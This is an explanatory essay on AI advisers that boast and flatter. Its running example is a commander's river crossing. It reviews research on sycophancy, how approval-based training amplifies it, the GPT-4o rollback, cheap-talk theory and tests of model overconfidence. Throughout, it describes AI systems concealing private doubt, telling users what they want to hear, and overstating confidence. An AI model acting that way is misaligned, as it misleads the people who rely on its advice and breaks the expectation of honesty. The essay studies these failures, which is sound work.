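# AI advisers that claim expertise and flatter: can decision-makers judge their honesty, and what does flattery do to decisions?

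## The adviser, the commander and the two questions

An AI adviser is an AI system that gives an opinion to a person who has to make a decision and answer for it. Most are now large language models, which are programs that learn from large amounts of text to answer questions in ordinary language. They can express more confidence than their record supports. They can also be sycophantic, meaning they tend to tell users what they want to hear even when that makes the answer less accurate. A commander, an executive or anyone else in charge who consults one therefore has to judge how far to trust it, as well as whether its advice is sound.

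Suppose a commander must decide whether to send a force across a river tonight. The commander thinks the crossing will probably succeed and says so when describing the plan to the AI adviser. The system describes itself as the most accurate planning system in the field, calls the plan excellent and recommends crossing. If the commander had supplied the same maps, forces and readings of the current without hinting at an opinion, the system would have recommended against crossing. That recommendation is the system's neutral answer, meaning the answer it gives when the question contains no sign of the user's own view, and the commander never sees it.

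This case raises two questions that are easy to confuse. The first is whether the commander can judge how honest the adviser is about its limits from the boast, the tone and the reasons in its reply. The second is whether the praise and agreement change the decision. Answering one question does not answer the other. One commander may see through the flattery and still skip the extra reconnaissance, because agreement is pleasant and time is short. Another may believe every word and be no worse off, because they would have ordered the crossing anyway. So evidence that people fail to spot a dishonest adviser does not yet show that the adviser does harm, and evidence that people distrust flatterers does not show that they decide well.

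### Four situations behind the same advice

Four different situations can look the same to the commander. The adviser may be right, in that it would have recommended the crossing to anybody and the crossing is a good bet. It may be wrong and not know it, for example because its map shows a ford that the spring floods washed out, in which case its neutral answer is also to cross. It may doubt the plan and conceal the doubt, as in the example. Or it may voice the doubt, but the commander stops reading at the word "excellent" and misses the fifth paragraph, which recommends crossing only if engineers confirm the state of the far bank.

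Only the adviser that conceals its doubt is dishonest. This distinction follows *The MASK Benchmark* (Ren, Agarwal and colleagues, 2025), a test built to separate honesty from accuracy. By its definitions, a model is inaccurate when it believes something false, and it lies when it states something other than what it believes and means the listener to accept it. "Belief" is a working term for the answer a model gives consistently when nobody is pressing it to say otherwise. To find it, Ren and colleagues ask several neutral questions about the same fact, and if the answers conflict, they record that the model has no belief. An adviser whose neutral answers about the river switch between crossing and waiting is therefore not hiding a settled view, but it is at fault for sounding sure.

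One objection to calling any of this dishonesty is that a language model has no motive to hide anything. Du, Xie and colleagues (2025) point out in *Alignment Without Understanding* that a human flatterer acts on purpose and for gain, while sycophancy in an AI system emerges from training data, optimisation and design choices. The objection seems fair as a point about motives, but it does little to help the commander, who still gets the opposite of the answer a neutral asker would get. Calling the adviser "dishonest" can mean only that its answers change in this way, without implying anything about what the system wants.

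The thinner meaning also has to cover omissions. Ren and colleagues deliberately count only stated falsehoods, not cases where a model withholds something true. An adviser that recommends the crossing without mentioning the current may have said nothing false, but that doesn't help the commander.

The outcome of the crossing does not show which situation it was, either. A crossing the adviser doubted may succeed, and a sound recommendation may end badly. Yet the situations need different fixes. Better maps help an adviser that is unknowingly wrong, but not one that withholds the right answer. Shortening the reply and putting the warning at the top helps only if the original reply contained a warning.

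### What the terms mean

Sycophantic agreement occurs when a model endorses a user's view but would answer differently if asked neutrally. In the example, it is the recommendation to cross. *Sycophancy Is Not One Thing* (Vennemeyer, Duong and colleagues, 2025) illustrates it with subtraction. A user claims that 18 − 12 is 5, and a model that answers 6 under a neutral prompt agrees that it is 5. If the user had claimed 6, the model's agreement would have been genuine, but the reply would have had the same form. The advice to cross the river can't be checked against a known answer beforehand, as the subtraction can, so it has to be compared with the answer the model gives when the commander's question is asked neutrally.

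The system can be right to change its answer, though, because the commander may have information that it lacks. Li, Barry and colleagues (2026), in *When Helpfulness Becomes Sycophancy*, propose that a reply is sycophantic only if three conditions hold: the user gives a cue, the reply shifts toward it, and the shift damages what they call epistemic integrity, which includes factual grounding, scrutiny of premises and honest uncertainty. "It will probably succeed" is a cue. A shift toward crossing would be ordinary updating on evidence if the commander had added that scouts had just found the current slack, but it is sycophantic if the commander has added only hope. Politeness and warmth do not count against a reply under this definition.

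Flattery is praise of the user or the user's work that does not depend on merit, such as calling a plan "excellent" when the system would have said the same of a worse one. *Sycophantic Praise* (2026) distinguishes agreement, which concerns whether a model adopts the user's position, from praise, which concerns how positively it evaluates the position, the contribution or the person. The adviser could call the plan brilliant and still advise against it, or agree without praise by saying only "cross". Its boast about being the most accurate system in the field is neither, because it praises the adviser. The boast matters mainly for whether the commander can judge the adviser, while the praise and the agreement matter mainly for the decision.

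Private doubt is a gap between the confidence a model states to the user and the confidence indicated by its neutral answer, written reasoning or internal states. The term implies nothing about whether the model has feelings. In the example, the adviser says "cross", but its neutral answer is against crossing. In *Confidently Deceptive*, Asad, Obadinma and colleagues (2026) make a related distinction between how likely a model reports an answer to be true and how firmly it would defend that answer. An adviser could rate an answer as unlikely to be true and still defend it firmly, and the commander would hear only the defence.

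Calibration is the match between stated confidence and actual success. If an adviser gives many plans an 80% chance of working, about 80% of them should work. Discrimination is the ability to give higher confidence to right answers than to wrong ones. Servajean and Servajean (2026), in *Measuring (some aspects of) the metacognition of AI*, give the extreme example of an adviser that states 100% confidence whenever it is right and 99% whenever it is wrong. It discriminates perfectly but is wildly overconfident. Conversely, if six in ten night crossings succeed, an adviser that says "60%" to every commander who asks is well calibrated but can't help them choose between tonight and tomorrow.

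A common score for discrimination is the area under the curve, or AUC. It is the chance that a randomly chosen right answer carries higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. *Generalization of Fine-Tuned Uncertainty Communication and Metacognition in Large Language Models* (2025) notes that the score depends only on how answers rank by confidence, not on the confidence levels themselves, so a high AUC does not show that any particular percentage is accurate. Calibration and discrimination can only be measured over many answers, so the commander cannot judge either from one reply.

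Overreliance is following advice when one's own judgement or a check would have done better. The commander overrelies by crossing on the adviser's word when an hour's reconnaissance would have shown that the ford was gone. For experiments, *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026) defines overreliance as accepting incorrect advice and under-reliance as rejecting correct advice. One source of overreliance is automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's recommendation over contrary evidence, as when the commander follows the adviser even though the engineers report soft ground.

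### How training on approval can produce sycophancy

Developers mostly don't set out to build an adviser that behaves like this, but their training methods can produce one. After a model has learned to predict text and imitate good answers, developers commonly train it with reinforcement learning from human feedback. People read two replies to the same message and pick the better one. A second model, called the reward model or preference model, learns from these choices to score any reply. The developer then adjusts the language model to make high-scoring replies more likely.

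The weak point in this training is the person who chooses between answers. Ajeya Cotra suggested in 2021 that such training could reward flawed answers that appeal to evaluators, and Ethan Perez and colleagues raised a similar worry in 2022. In *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023) took up that hypothesis and argued that human preferences were probably part of the cause of sycophancy. For example, a rater who compares "excellent plan, cross" with "do not cross" never finds out what happened at the river, so they can reward only what reads well, and agreement often reads well.

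Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, set the mechanism out in two steps. Write r(x, y) for the score of reply y to message x. In the standard model of comparisons, the chance that a rater prefers reply y to reply y′ is

σ(r(x, y) − r(x, y′)), where σ(t) = 1 / (1 + e^(−t)).

So a steady lean among raters toward agreement turns into a higher score for agreement. Idealised training then reweights what the model would have said before:

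π_new(y | x) ∝ π_old(y | x) · e^(β·r(x, y)),

where π is the probability of a reply and β measures how hard the developer optimises. Some invented numbers show the effect. Suppose raters pick the endorsing reply over the warning in 73 of 100 comparisons, which corresponds to a score gap of 1. Suppose also that before this stage the model endorsed the crossing in 20 of 100 attempts. With β = 2 the odds of endorsement rise by a factor of e², about 7.4, and the model now endorses the crossing in about 65 of 100. A moderate lean among the raters has become the model's usual answer. A model that had endorsed the plan in only 1 attempt in 100 would rise to about 7, so a firm prior view gives some protection.

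In this account, optimisation amplifies any lean in the raters' scores but does not create it. If raters reliably scored corrections higher, the same optimisation would reduce sycophancy. The washed-out ford is a failure of competence. Shapira and colleagues distinguish such failures, which occur even when the user has signalled no view, from sycophantic ones.

The boast may have a similar origin. According to *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), such training can upset calibration, possibly because reward models tend to favour confident responses.

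In April 2025, OpenAI updated GPT‑4o, a model in its ChatGPT service, and began withdrawing the update within days because the model had become noticeably more sycophantic. In an early assessment, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), OpenAI said it believed that several changes, including a new reward signal from users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks, had together weakened the main signal holding sycophancy in check. Some expert testers had felt that the model was slightly off, but users in a small trial liked it, and the company launched the update. Because the trial measured users' approval, a model that had learned to please would do well in it.

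Human approval is probably not the only source of sycophancy, which Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026) define in *From Preference Data to Personalization* as inappropriate agreement. They examined three collections of human comparisons and judged the preference for validating replies to be weak and often concentrated where agreement was warranted. They point to two further sources of pressure. One is the AI judge that many developers now use in place of human raters. Asked to write grading criteria for "social harmony", a model produced a rubric that rewarded replies for avoiding contentious corrections even when the user was factually wrong. The other is personalisation, where the system reads a profile of the user just before the question. If that profile includes a commander's views, the adviser has more opinions it can agree with.

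### What each kind of evidence can measure

Theorists work out what a rational commander should infer when an adviser boasts or agrees, given assumptions about what the adviser knows and what it gains by pleasing the commander. They can show that a boast or agreement carries no information under those assumptions. Finding out how often real systems and commanders fit the assumptions requires observation.

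Tests of models come closest to observing concealed doubt. A researcher can give a system the same plan with and without the commander's opinion, as many times as needed, and compare the replies. But the tests differ from the commander's situation. Many use questions with a known answer, and Ren and colleagues deliberately exclude matters of opinion, whereas the commander is asking for a judgement about an uncertain night. The tests also don't include a person receiving the advice. Batzner, Stocker and colleagues (2025), in *Sycophancy Claims about Language Models*, object that research on sycophancy in models does not evaluate human perception, although the concept is about people. A test can show that the answer changed, but not whether a commander would have noticed or cared.

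Experiments on people can test how an adviser affects the person it advises. Researchers randomly assign participants to advisers that differ in one respect, such as praise, and compare what the participants then do. The conclusions they can draw depend on what they record. Raees and Papangelis distinguish trust, an attitude that people report, from reliance, which is behaviour that others can observe. A commander may rate the adviser poorly and follow it anyway. Reliance is also hard to interpret unless the researcher knows which pieces of advice were wrong.

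The effect of an adviser's agreement is especially hard to measure. In the usual experiment, participants make a decision, see the advice and can then revise. When the adviser agrees, they often have nothing to revise, so researchers have to look for the effect in raised confidence or skipped checks. *Measuring and mitigating overreliance to build human-compatible AI* (2025) argues that conversation makes measurement harder still, because the advice comes as complex text instead of a single recommendation. The commander might accept the adviser's crossing point but reject its timing. The participants are also rarely commanders. Of the 22 experiments that Raees and Papangelis reviewed, 20 used novices.

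Studies of executives, consultants and teams involve people with experience, reputations and colleagues who may object, so they can show whether expertise offers any protection. But an organisation carries out a real plan only once, so nobody sees how it would have fared on the opposite advice. Military exercises and war games add rank, time pressure and an opponent, but their outcomes depend on an umpire's rules.

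Researchers test remedies for flattery by comparing decisions, or a model's replies, with and without a fix such as a neutral second question. They need to count both flattery and unwarranted objections as errors. Bhattacharjee and colleagues label strong challenges to valid claims as inappropriate pushback. A system trained hard against flattery could start making such challenges and talk the commander out of a crossing that would have worked.

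## What theory predicts about boasts and agreement

Before the commander asks about the river, the adviser describes itself as the most accurate planning system in the field. The usual measure of how much such a statement counts as evidence is the likelihood ratio, which is the probability of hearing the statement if it is true divided by the probability of hearing it if it is false. Under Bayes' rule, the formula for revising a probability in light of evidence, the new odds that the statement is true are the old odds multiplied by this ratio, so a ratio of 1 leaves them unchanged.

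A boast has a ratio close to 1 because a poor adviser can make it as easily as a good one. Suppose the commander thinks the system is equally likely to be good or poor, and that 95% of good systems and 90% of poor ones would claim to be the best. The ratio is 0.95/0.90, or about 1.06, so the commander's confidence that the system is good should rise from 50% to a little over 51%. If every system makes the claim, it shouldn't rise at all. If ten vendors each advertise the most accurate planner, at least nine of them are wrong. Similarly, the commander learns little about a plan when a system calls it excellent if the system says that about nearly every plan.

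### Cheap talk

Economists call communication cheap talk when the listener can't verify what the speaker says and the speaker faces no direct penalty for lying. *Strategic Communication with Lying Costs* places cheap talk at one end of a continuum and verifiable disclosure, where speakers can withhold information but can't lie, at the other. The adviser's boast is close to cheap talk. It would be more credible if the vendor had to pay for every failed recommendation, because advertising a poor system as the best would then be expensive.

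Cheap talk can still be informative if the speaker and the listener want similar things. MIT OpenCourseWare's lecture slides *Cheap Talk* describe the two extremes. With identical interests, there is an equilibrium (a pattern in which neither side would gain by changing only its own behaviour) where the speaker reveals everything. When one side's gain is the other's loss, the listener does no better than with messages that carry no information, known as "babbling".

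Sobel and Crawford (1982), in *Strategic Information Transmission*, worked out the cases in between and showed that a speaker whose interests differ somewhat from the listener's in effect reports only the range in which the truth lies. Hasani Balyani, Mousavi Davoudi and colleagues (2026), in *Truthful AI Advisors*, use a simple version of this model that fits the river example. Let ω be the share of the force that should cross tonight, with every value from 0 to 1 equally likely. Only the adviser knows ω. The commander wants to send ω, the adviser prefers ω + b, and both know b.

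Suppose b is 0.12. If the commander took every figure literally, the adviser would add 0.12 to the truth. A commander who expected this would subtract 0.12, which would give the adviser a reason to add more. The adviser therefore can't credibly report exact figures, but it can still send a coarse message. In the most informative equilibrium, it says "few" when ω is below 0.26 and "many" when ω is above. The commander responds with the midpoint of the range, sending 0.13 or 0.63 of the force. When ω is exactly 0.26, the adviser would like the commander to send 0.38, which is halfway between the two responses, so it gains nothing by choosing one message over the other. When b is 0.01, the adviser can credibly distinguish up to seven ranges. When b is 0.25 or more, the only equilibrium is babbling.

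A vendor wants customers to consult its system whether the system is good or poor, so it has the same reason to claim expertise in either case, and customers can't judge the system's quality from the claim. There is more reason to trust the system's advice about the crossing, since the vendor presumably also does better when its customers' crossings succeed.

But shared interests don't guarantee candid advice. In *Pandering to Persuade*, Che, Dessein and Kartik (2013) study an adviser who shares the decision-maker's preferences among several projects but gives no weight to the decision-maker's gain from choosing none. When that outside option is moderately attractive, the adviser leans toward whichever project looks better, even if another would be better for both. For example, an adviser who knows that the northern ford is the best choice might recommend the southern one, expecting that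 the commander would find the northern one unconvincing and stay put.

### How a novice can judge an expert

Since the boast is worth so little, the commander needs other evidence about the adviser. Plato raised the problem in the *Charmides*, where Socrates wonders whether a man can tell a real doctor from an impostor. Goldman (2001), in *Experts*, asks how a novice can choose between two experts who disagree. His novice either has no opinions in the field or doesn't trust them enough to use them. *No Trespassing! Abandoning the Novice/Expert Problem* describes two broad approaches, settling the issue oneself or assessing the people testifying about it, and calls the first extremely unpromising because training gives experts a significant edge. The commander is better placed than the novice because engineers can go and look at the ford, but with no time for reconnaissance, the commander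 has to judge the adviser.

Goldman lists five possible sources of evidence: the experts' arguments, agreement from other experts, appraisals by people qualified to rate experts (including formal credentials), evidence of interests and biases, and past track records.

A language model can supply any number of arguments, but a novice can check only some of the statements in them. Anyone with a map can check that the ford lies two kilometres north of the bridge. Goldman uses the term esoteric for claims a novice cannot check, such as how floods reshape a riverbed, and the conclusion usually depends on claims like these. He thinks a novice can still learn something indirectly by watching two experts argue. If one rebuts every point and the other cannot answer, that is some sign that the first has greater expertise. A lone adviser has no opponent, so the commander can judge it only by its quickness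 and polish. Goldman regards these as problematic signs because skilled debaters and well-coached witnesses have them too. He cites Scott Brewer's warning that demeanour is least trustworthy where there is a lucrative market for it, and training on human approval looks rather like such a market.

Any credentials the adviser recites are just more boasts, because a real credential comes from a third party. The commander would have to get test results from whoever ran the test.

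Interests are often easier to discover. Goldman cites a comparison of published reports on new cancer drugs, in which 38% of studies sponsored by nonprofits reached unfavourable conclusions, compared with 5% of those sponsored by pharmaceutical companies. A commander can easily learn who sells the adviser. Goldman worries more about a bias shared across a whole field, because a novice will then mistake shared bias for corroboration. That worry seems to apply here, because if several developers train their models on the same kind of approval, a second system from another firm may well endorse the crossing for the same bad reason as the first.

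Goldman thinks track records may be the novice's best evidence, because anybody may later be able to assess a statement that only an expert can assess today. His example is a prediction of a solar eclipse over Santa Fe in 2130. Likewise, a novice who finds it hard to judge tonight whether the ford will hold can easily check tomorrow morning.

### What agreement is worth

Agreement from other experts needs more care, because agreement is what the sycophantic adviser offers. Suppose X believes that a plan will work and Y concurs. Goldman shows that Y's opinion adds evidence only if

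P(Y agrees | X believes it and it is true) > P(Y agrees | X believes it and it is false).

If the two probabilities are equal, Goldman calls Y a non-discriminating reflector of X. Even someone who agrees with X only 40% of the time adds no evidence if that rate is the same whether X is right or wrong. Goldman has in mind a guru's followers, whose number shouldn't impress an outsider. In the river example, X is the commander, so a purely sycophantic adviser repeats the commander's own opinion and the commander counts it as a second one.

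In *When experts disagree*, Coady objects that Goldman's principle about non-independent opinions is not true in general and that its formal proof relies on an illegitimate assumption. The numbers below don't depend on who is right, because they include explicit rates at which the adviser agrees with good plans and with bad ones.

Suppose the commander gives the crossing a 60% chance before asking anyone. An honest adviser judges such plans correctly 80% of the time, whether they are good or bad. With probability s the adviser agrees regardless of its own judgement, and otherwise it answers honestly. It then endorses a good plan with probability s + 0.8(1 − s) and a bad one with probability s + 0.2(1 − s), so the likelihood ratio of its agreement is

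(s + 0.8(1 − s)) / (s + 0.2(1 − s)).

The table shows what happens over 100 plans like this one.

| s | Endorsements | Ratio of an endorsement | Chance of success after an endorsement | Warnings | Chance of success after a warning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 56 | 4 | 86% | 44 | 27% |
| 0.5 | 78 | 1.5 | 69% | 22 | 27% |
| 0.9 | 96 | 1.07 | 62% | 4 | 27% |
| 1 | 100 | 1 | 60% | 0 | – |

Sycophancy makes an adviser's endorsements less informative, but not its warnings. The adviser warns against a good plan with probability 0.2(1 − s) and against a bad one with probability 0.8(1 − s). The factor (1 − s) cancels, so the ratio of the two is 1/4 for every s below 1. Warnings become rarer, but a commander who gets one should take it as seriously as one from an honest adviser. This assumes that the system never objects just for show. If its developer has trained it to raise objections whatever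 the plan, its warnings become less informative too.

A commander might assume that s is 0 when it is really 0.5. After an endorsement, they would believe the crossing has an 86% chance of success when the true chance is 69%. The risk of failure is therefore 31%, more than double the 14% they think they are accepting. Of the 78 plans the adviser endorses, they would expect about 67 to succeed, but 54 do. If they cross only when they believe the chance of success is at least 75%, they would go ahead with all 78 crossings, but would make none if they knew the correct figure.

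Even so, the half-sycophantic adviser still helps. A commander who crosses when it endorses and waits when it warns makes the right call on 70 plans in 100, compared with 60 for always crossing and 80 with an honest adviser. So the damage comes mostly from discounting endorsements by the wrong amount, and in practice the commander doesn't know s. An endorsement gives some evidence about s. If the commander thinks the adviser is equally likely to be wholly honest or wholly sycophantic, one endorsement should raise the probability of "wholly sycophantic" from 50% to 64%, and one warning should lower it to zero. This is because the sycophant always endorses, while the honest adviser does so only 56% of the time.

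The example also treats the adviser's honest judgement as independent of the commander's, although some movement toward the commander's view can be ordinary updating. To separate such updating from sycophancy, *BASIL* (Atwell, Heydari and colleagues, 2025) proposes asking a model a question in three versions: with no opinion, with an opinion from an unspecified third party, and with the same opinion presented as the user's own. It measures sycophancy by how much more the model moves toward the opinion when it is the user's than when it is the third party's.

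Even when the adviser has good reason to move toward the commander's view, the commander can end up counting that view twice. The 60% already includes it, so if the adviser's answer also draws on it, multiplying the odds by 4 counts it again. The commander therefore learns most when the adviser answers without knowing the commander's view.

### How long a track record takes

Suppose the commander wants to know whether an adviser is right 90% of the time or only 70%, and starts with no idea which. Each correct answer multiplies the odds in favour of the better adviser by 0.9/0.7, about 1.29. Each mistake divides them by 0.3/0.1, which is 3, so one mistake cancels more than four correct answers. If the adviser really is the 90% one, the logarithm of the odds grows on average by

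0.9 · ln(0.9/0.7) + 0.1 · ln(0.1/0.3) ≈ 0.116

per case. Odds of 20 to 1 correspond to a logarithm of about 3.0, so getting there takes about 26 scored cases on average. Finer distinctions take far longer: separating a 90% adviser from an 85% one at the same odds takes about 275 cases.

A company that forecasts weekly sales has 26 cases in half a year. A commander who orders a contested river crossing twice a year needs thirteen years to get as many, and the vendor will have replaced the model many times by then. Results from easier or more frequent tasks can substitute for the missing cases only if skill at those tasks carries over to river crossings.

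Sycophancy also makes an adviser's record harder to interpret. An adviser that always agrees is right as often as the commander, so a commander with good judgement will see an impressive record and credit the machine. And outcomes are missing where they'd be most useful, because if the commander heeds a warning and doesn't cross the river, nobody learns whether the crossing would have failed. A staff can partly check for sycophancy without outcomes by running old plans through the adviser and counting its objections. If about 60% of the commander's plans are sound, an honest adviser that judges 80% of plans correctly should object to roughly 44 in 100. One that objects to 22 is either sycophantic or bad at spotting flaws.

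Vardi and Sedoc (2026), in *Epistemic Warrant for LLM Recommendations*, propose a way to assess recommendations when no correct answer is available. They test whether a recommendation stays the same when they repeat the question, reorder or reword the options, add plausible detail, and finally move to related situations. A recommendation gets no warrant if it fails under repetition or rewording, and strong warrant if it passes every test. Across seven models, independent people also tended to agree on the recommendations with more warrant, and this relationship was statistically significant for six of the models. The tests can help catch an adviser that has no settled view, but they are weaker against sycophancy, because an adviser may endorse the crossing every time if the question always includes the commander's opinion. Vardi and Sedoc also distinguish warrant from truth, since a stable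 recommendation can still be wrong.

### Why subordinates say yes

The value of s in the river example was assumed, but economists have a theory of where s comes from in human organisations. Prendergast (1993), in *A Theory of "Yes Men"*, shows that workers have an incentive to conform to their supervisor's opinion when firms use subjective performance evaluation. This incentive arises from the firm's reasonable need to get workers to make an effort.

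Overcoming Bias' *Why Yes Men* models a boss who needs to estimate some quantity X. A worker can study the problem and form an estimate S, which becomes more accurate with effort. The boss has a rougher estimate, B. If nobody will learn the true X, the boss can reward effort only by checking how close S is to B. This works as long as the worker has no idea what B is, because the best way to get close to B is then to find out X. Once the worker can learn something about B directly, doing that is a better use of their time than studying X.

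In an invented example of this distortion, a scout measures a ford as 1.8 metres deep, while the commander, whose typical error is twice the scout's, believes it is 1.2 metres. The best combined estimate gives the scout's figure four times the weight and comes to about 1.7 metres, so an honest scout who knew the commander's view would move slightly toward it. A scout whose promotion depends on matching the commander would report 1.2 metres.

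Prendergast concludes that firms may do better to give up incentive contracts to keep their workers honest, and that the urge to conform probably makes decisions more centralised. The Overcoming Bias post raises the good objection that bosses in this model should hide their opinions until the last moment, whereas real bosses of yes-men tend to announce them. It suggests that these bosses may be displaying dominance, or that their own superiors judge them by whether their subordinates agree with them.

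The analogy with a trained model holds on the central point, because in both cases someone who can't check the truth rewards answers for how good they seem. Sharma and colleagues analysed existing data on human preferences and found that people were more likely to prefer a response when it matched the user's views. The people comparing replies in training are in the position of Prendergast's boss, and a commander who writes "it will probably succeed" tells the model B directly.

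The analogy also predicts that the problem should shrink where performance can be checked objectively. Prendergast's workers conform because their evaluation is subjective. Shapira and colleagues similarly distinguish rewards learned from people's preferences from verifiable ones, such as whether a program passes its tests. A correctly specified verifiable reward gives no credit for agreeing. Advice about a river crossing has no such check, so training an AI on verifiable tasks helps the commander only if the habit carries over to that kind of advice.

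A published reply, *Comment on Canice Prendergast's A Theory of 'Yes Men'* (2001), argues that firms full of yes-men lose money and tend to go bankrupt, so the real problem is in government, where market feedback is weak or absent. That would include an army. The argument is less reassuring about AI vendors than about ordinary firms, because customers may prefer the system that agrees with them.

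The analogy fails because the incentives act at different times. A subordinate is thinking about the next promotion, so a commander can change the incentive by rewarding dissent. A model's tendencies come from rewards other people gave it during training. If the commander tells the model that dissent is welcome, its answer may change, but only the developer can change the incentives that produced the tendency. Prendergast's worker also has to spend effort learning the boss's opinion, while the model reads it in the question.

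In the account by Shapira and colleagues, a firm prior view gives a model some protection, so s probably varies from question to question. It may be low on arithmetic and high on an uncertain night crossing, where the commander most wants a second opinion.

### Where the models need testing

Cheap-talk theory assumes that both sides know how their interests differ and reason strategically about it. Hasani Balyani and colleagues tested the adviser's half of that assumption by having eight language models play the sender in the game with ω and b. The models mostly stated the true figure plus their bias, so a listener can recover the true figure by subtracting the bias. On a scale where 0 means no information and 1 means full revelation, their messages scored about 0.82 at b = 0.12, compared with 0.18 for the theory's most informative equilibrium. Telling the models to maximise their own payoff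 made a negligible difference. But when told how many ranges the equilibrium has, the stronger reasoning models stated a correct range in 20% to 99% of messages, so at least some of them could be strategically vague but didn't do so unprompted.

This is mildly reassuring about deliberate manipulation, but we can learn little from it about sycophancy. The bias in the game was constant and was stated in the instructions. A sycophantic bias changes direction with the user's opinion, and nobody tells the commander how large it is.

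People also depart from the theory. In *Leveraging private information when interests diverge* (Dominguez-Martinez and Sloof, 2026), participants played managers and better-informed workers choosing among three projects. Both wanted the same project in three of four possible situations and had opposed preferences in the fourth. Workers almost always told the truth when interests matched and distorted it when they clashed. Overall, their messages carried more information than the simpler equilibria predict, possibly because a modest share of managers took messages at face value, which gave even strategic workers a reason to keep them meaningful. If an AI adviser behaved like those workers, a commander would come to trust it because it was truthful on the many questions where their interests matched, but that record would be a poor guide to its honesty when their interests clashed.

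The Bayesian commander knows s and so discounts agreement by the right amount, but real commanders have to estimate s, and tests of models can at least help them do so more precisely. It is an empirical question whether people discount agreement at all or become surer each time they hear it. According to *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI* (2026), it is still unclear how sycophancy shapes beliefs.

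## Tests of whether AI systems know their own limits

An AI adviser can admit or conceal doubt only if it has some information about where it is likely to fail. If it is equally confident when it is right and when it is wrong, a decision-maker gains nothing by asking it to be candid. Researchers test for this information by asking a model how likely it is to succeed at a task, then having it attempt the task and scoring the result. Many of these tests use programming tasks because a computer can check whether a program works.

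In the invented table below, two advisers forecast their success at six staff calculations. Both then get the same three right.

| Calculation | Adviser A's forecast | Adviser B's forecast | Result for both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fuel for the convoy | 95% | 50% | Right |
| Load limit of the bridge | 90% | 50% | Right |
| Speed of the current | 85% | 50% | Wrong |
| Marching time | 80% | 50% | Right |
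| Depth of the ford | 70% | 50% | Wrong |
| Firmness of the far bank | 60% | 50% | Wrong |

Adviser A forecasts 80% on average but is right half the time, so it is overconfident by 30 percentage points. Its discrimination is good, however. Pairing each right answer with each wrong one gives nine pairs, and A gave the right answer the higher forecast in eight of them (the exception is the pair of marching time and the current). Its AUROC (also written AUC) is therefore 8/9, or 0.89. Adviser B is perfectly calibrated, but it gives every answer the same forecast, so every pair is a tie. Each tie counts as half, which gives an AUROC of 0.5.

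A would be more useful to a staff that keeps records, because the staff can learn to subtract 30 points from A's forecasts. No correction will make B's forecasts show which calculation needs redoing. A commander who has no records and sees only the 85% for the current is worse off with A.

The Brier score combines both qualities. It is the average squared difference between the forecast and the result, counting success as 1 and failure as 0, so lower is better. A scores 0.27 and B scores 0.25. Saying 50% every time scores 0.25, so a higher score is worse than saying "I don't know" to every question.

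### Forecasts before the attempt

Barkan, Black and Sourbut (2025), in *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?*, ran this test on three families of models (Meta's Llama, OpenAI's GPT and Anthropic's Claude) with 1,140 short Python tasks. They warned each model in the prompt that failing after predicting success would be a very serious mistake, and asked for its chance of success as a single percentage. Every model overestimated its success rate, but most still did better than chance at telling the tasks they could solve from those they couldn't.

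Only the Claude family fitted the researchers' expectation that newer and more capable models would do substantially better. Its overconfidence fell steadily as general capability rose, and its AUROC appeared to improve, although most Claude models still discriminated less well than several Llama and GPT models. The other two families showed no trend. So a more capable adviser's confidence isn't necessarily a more reliable guide to its limits.

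Barkan and colleagues switched off the models' hidden reasoning for these tasks. With reasoning on, a model could have solved the task first and then reported on its solution instead of forecasting. This limits how well the tests represent a commander's adviser, which would normally be free to reason. The models have also been superseded, including the newest two, GPT 5.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.5.

Overconfidence has persisted in later models. *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence* (Kaddour, Patel and colleagues, 2026) tested GPT-5.2-Codex, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5, which also now have successors, on 100 harder software tasks. Gemini's forecasts of success averaged 99% before any work began, but it succeeded on 22% of the tasks.

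*Blind Spots* (Suvarna, Desai and Elgohary, 2026), the most recent test, compares GLM-5.2, a large model with freely downloadable weights, with two models small enough to run on a consumer device. GLM-5.2 was overconfident by 13 points on one set of command-line tasks and by 15 on a harder set, while the small models were overconfident by 22 to 41 points. On one task, GLM-5.2 and the small Qwen3.5-9B both forecast an 88% chance of success. GLM-5.2 solved it in 26 of 32 attempts and Qwen in none, so a user who saw only the forecasts couldn't have known which model would do better.

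On the easier set, the small models had Brier scores of 0.30 to 0.40, so they would have done better by saying 50% every time. GLM-5.2 scored 0.21. It solved about 73% of attempts, and forecasting 73% for every task would have scored about 0.20, so by this measure its forecasts were no more useful than its average success rate. The small models' results matter to a commander with a poor data link, who may have to rely on a small model that runs locally.

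### Does a model act on the confidence it states?

A model might tell the user it has a 90% chance of success but act as if the chance were lower, which would be a form of private doubt. In a second experiment that bears on this, Barkan and colleagues offered each model nine contracts in a row, each paying $1 for a working program and costing $1 for a faulty one. For each contract, the model saw the history of earlier ones, stated its chance of success, and accepted or declined. The researchers chose tasks so that the model could solve half of them on average. Accepting every contract would therefore earn nothing on average, while accepting only the solvable ones would earn an average of 50 cents per contract offered. They repeated this with 512 different sequences.

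GPT 4.1 hardly changed its forecasts, kept accepting contracts and earned roughly nothing. By the fifth contract, Claude Sonnet 3.5 was accepting only about half of them, and its profits rose, although it had become no better at telling which tasks it could do. Other Claude Sonnet models and GPT 4.5 also earned much more with experience, but every model's average forecast stayed above 50%.

The models' choices were fairly consistent with their forecasts. Each tended to accept contracts above some threshold of stated confidence and decline those below it. If p is the chance of success, a contract is worth p − (1 − p) = 2p − 1 dollars on average, so someone indifferent to risk would accept anything above 50%. The models required a higher chance than that, which Barkan and colleagues interpret as risk aversion. They conclude that the choices were approximately rational given the forecasts, but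 that the forecasts were too high. On that reading, the overconfidence is an honest error, because the models act on the same forecasts they give users.

The results could also mean that a model consistently overstates its confidence. If it gave 70% as its confidence whenever it acted as if the chance were 50%, its choices would still follow a threshold in stated confidence, and it would still look risk-averse. Barkan and colleagues acknowledge that stated confidence may differ from a "true confidence" that guides decisions, although they take the consistency as a sign that the reports are reliable. The experiment shows that stated confidence is connected to behaviour, but it can't rule out consistent overstatement.

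### Forecasts during and after the work

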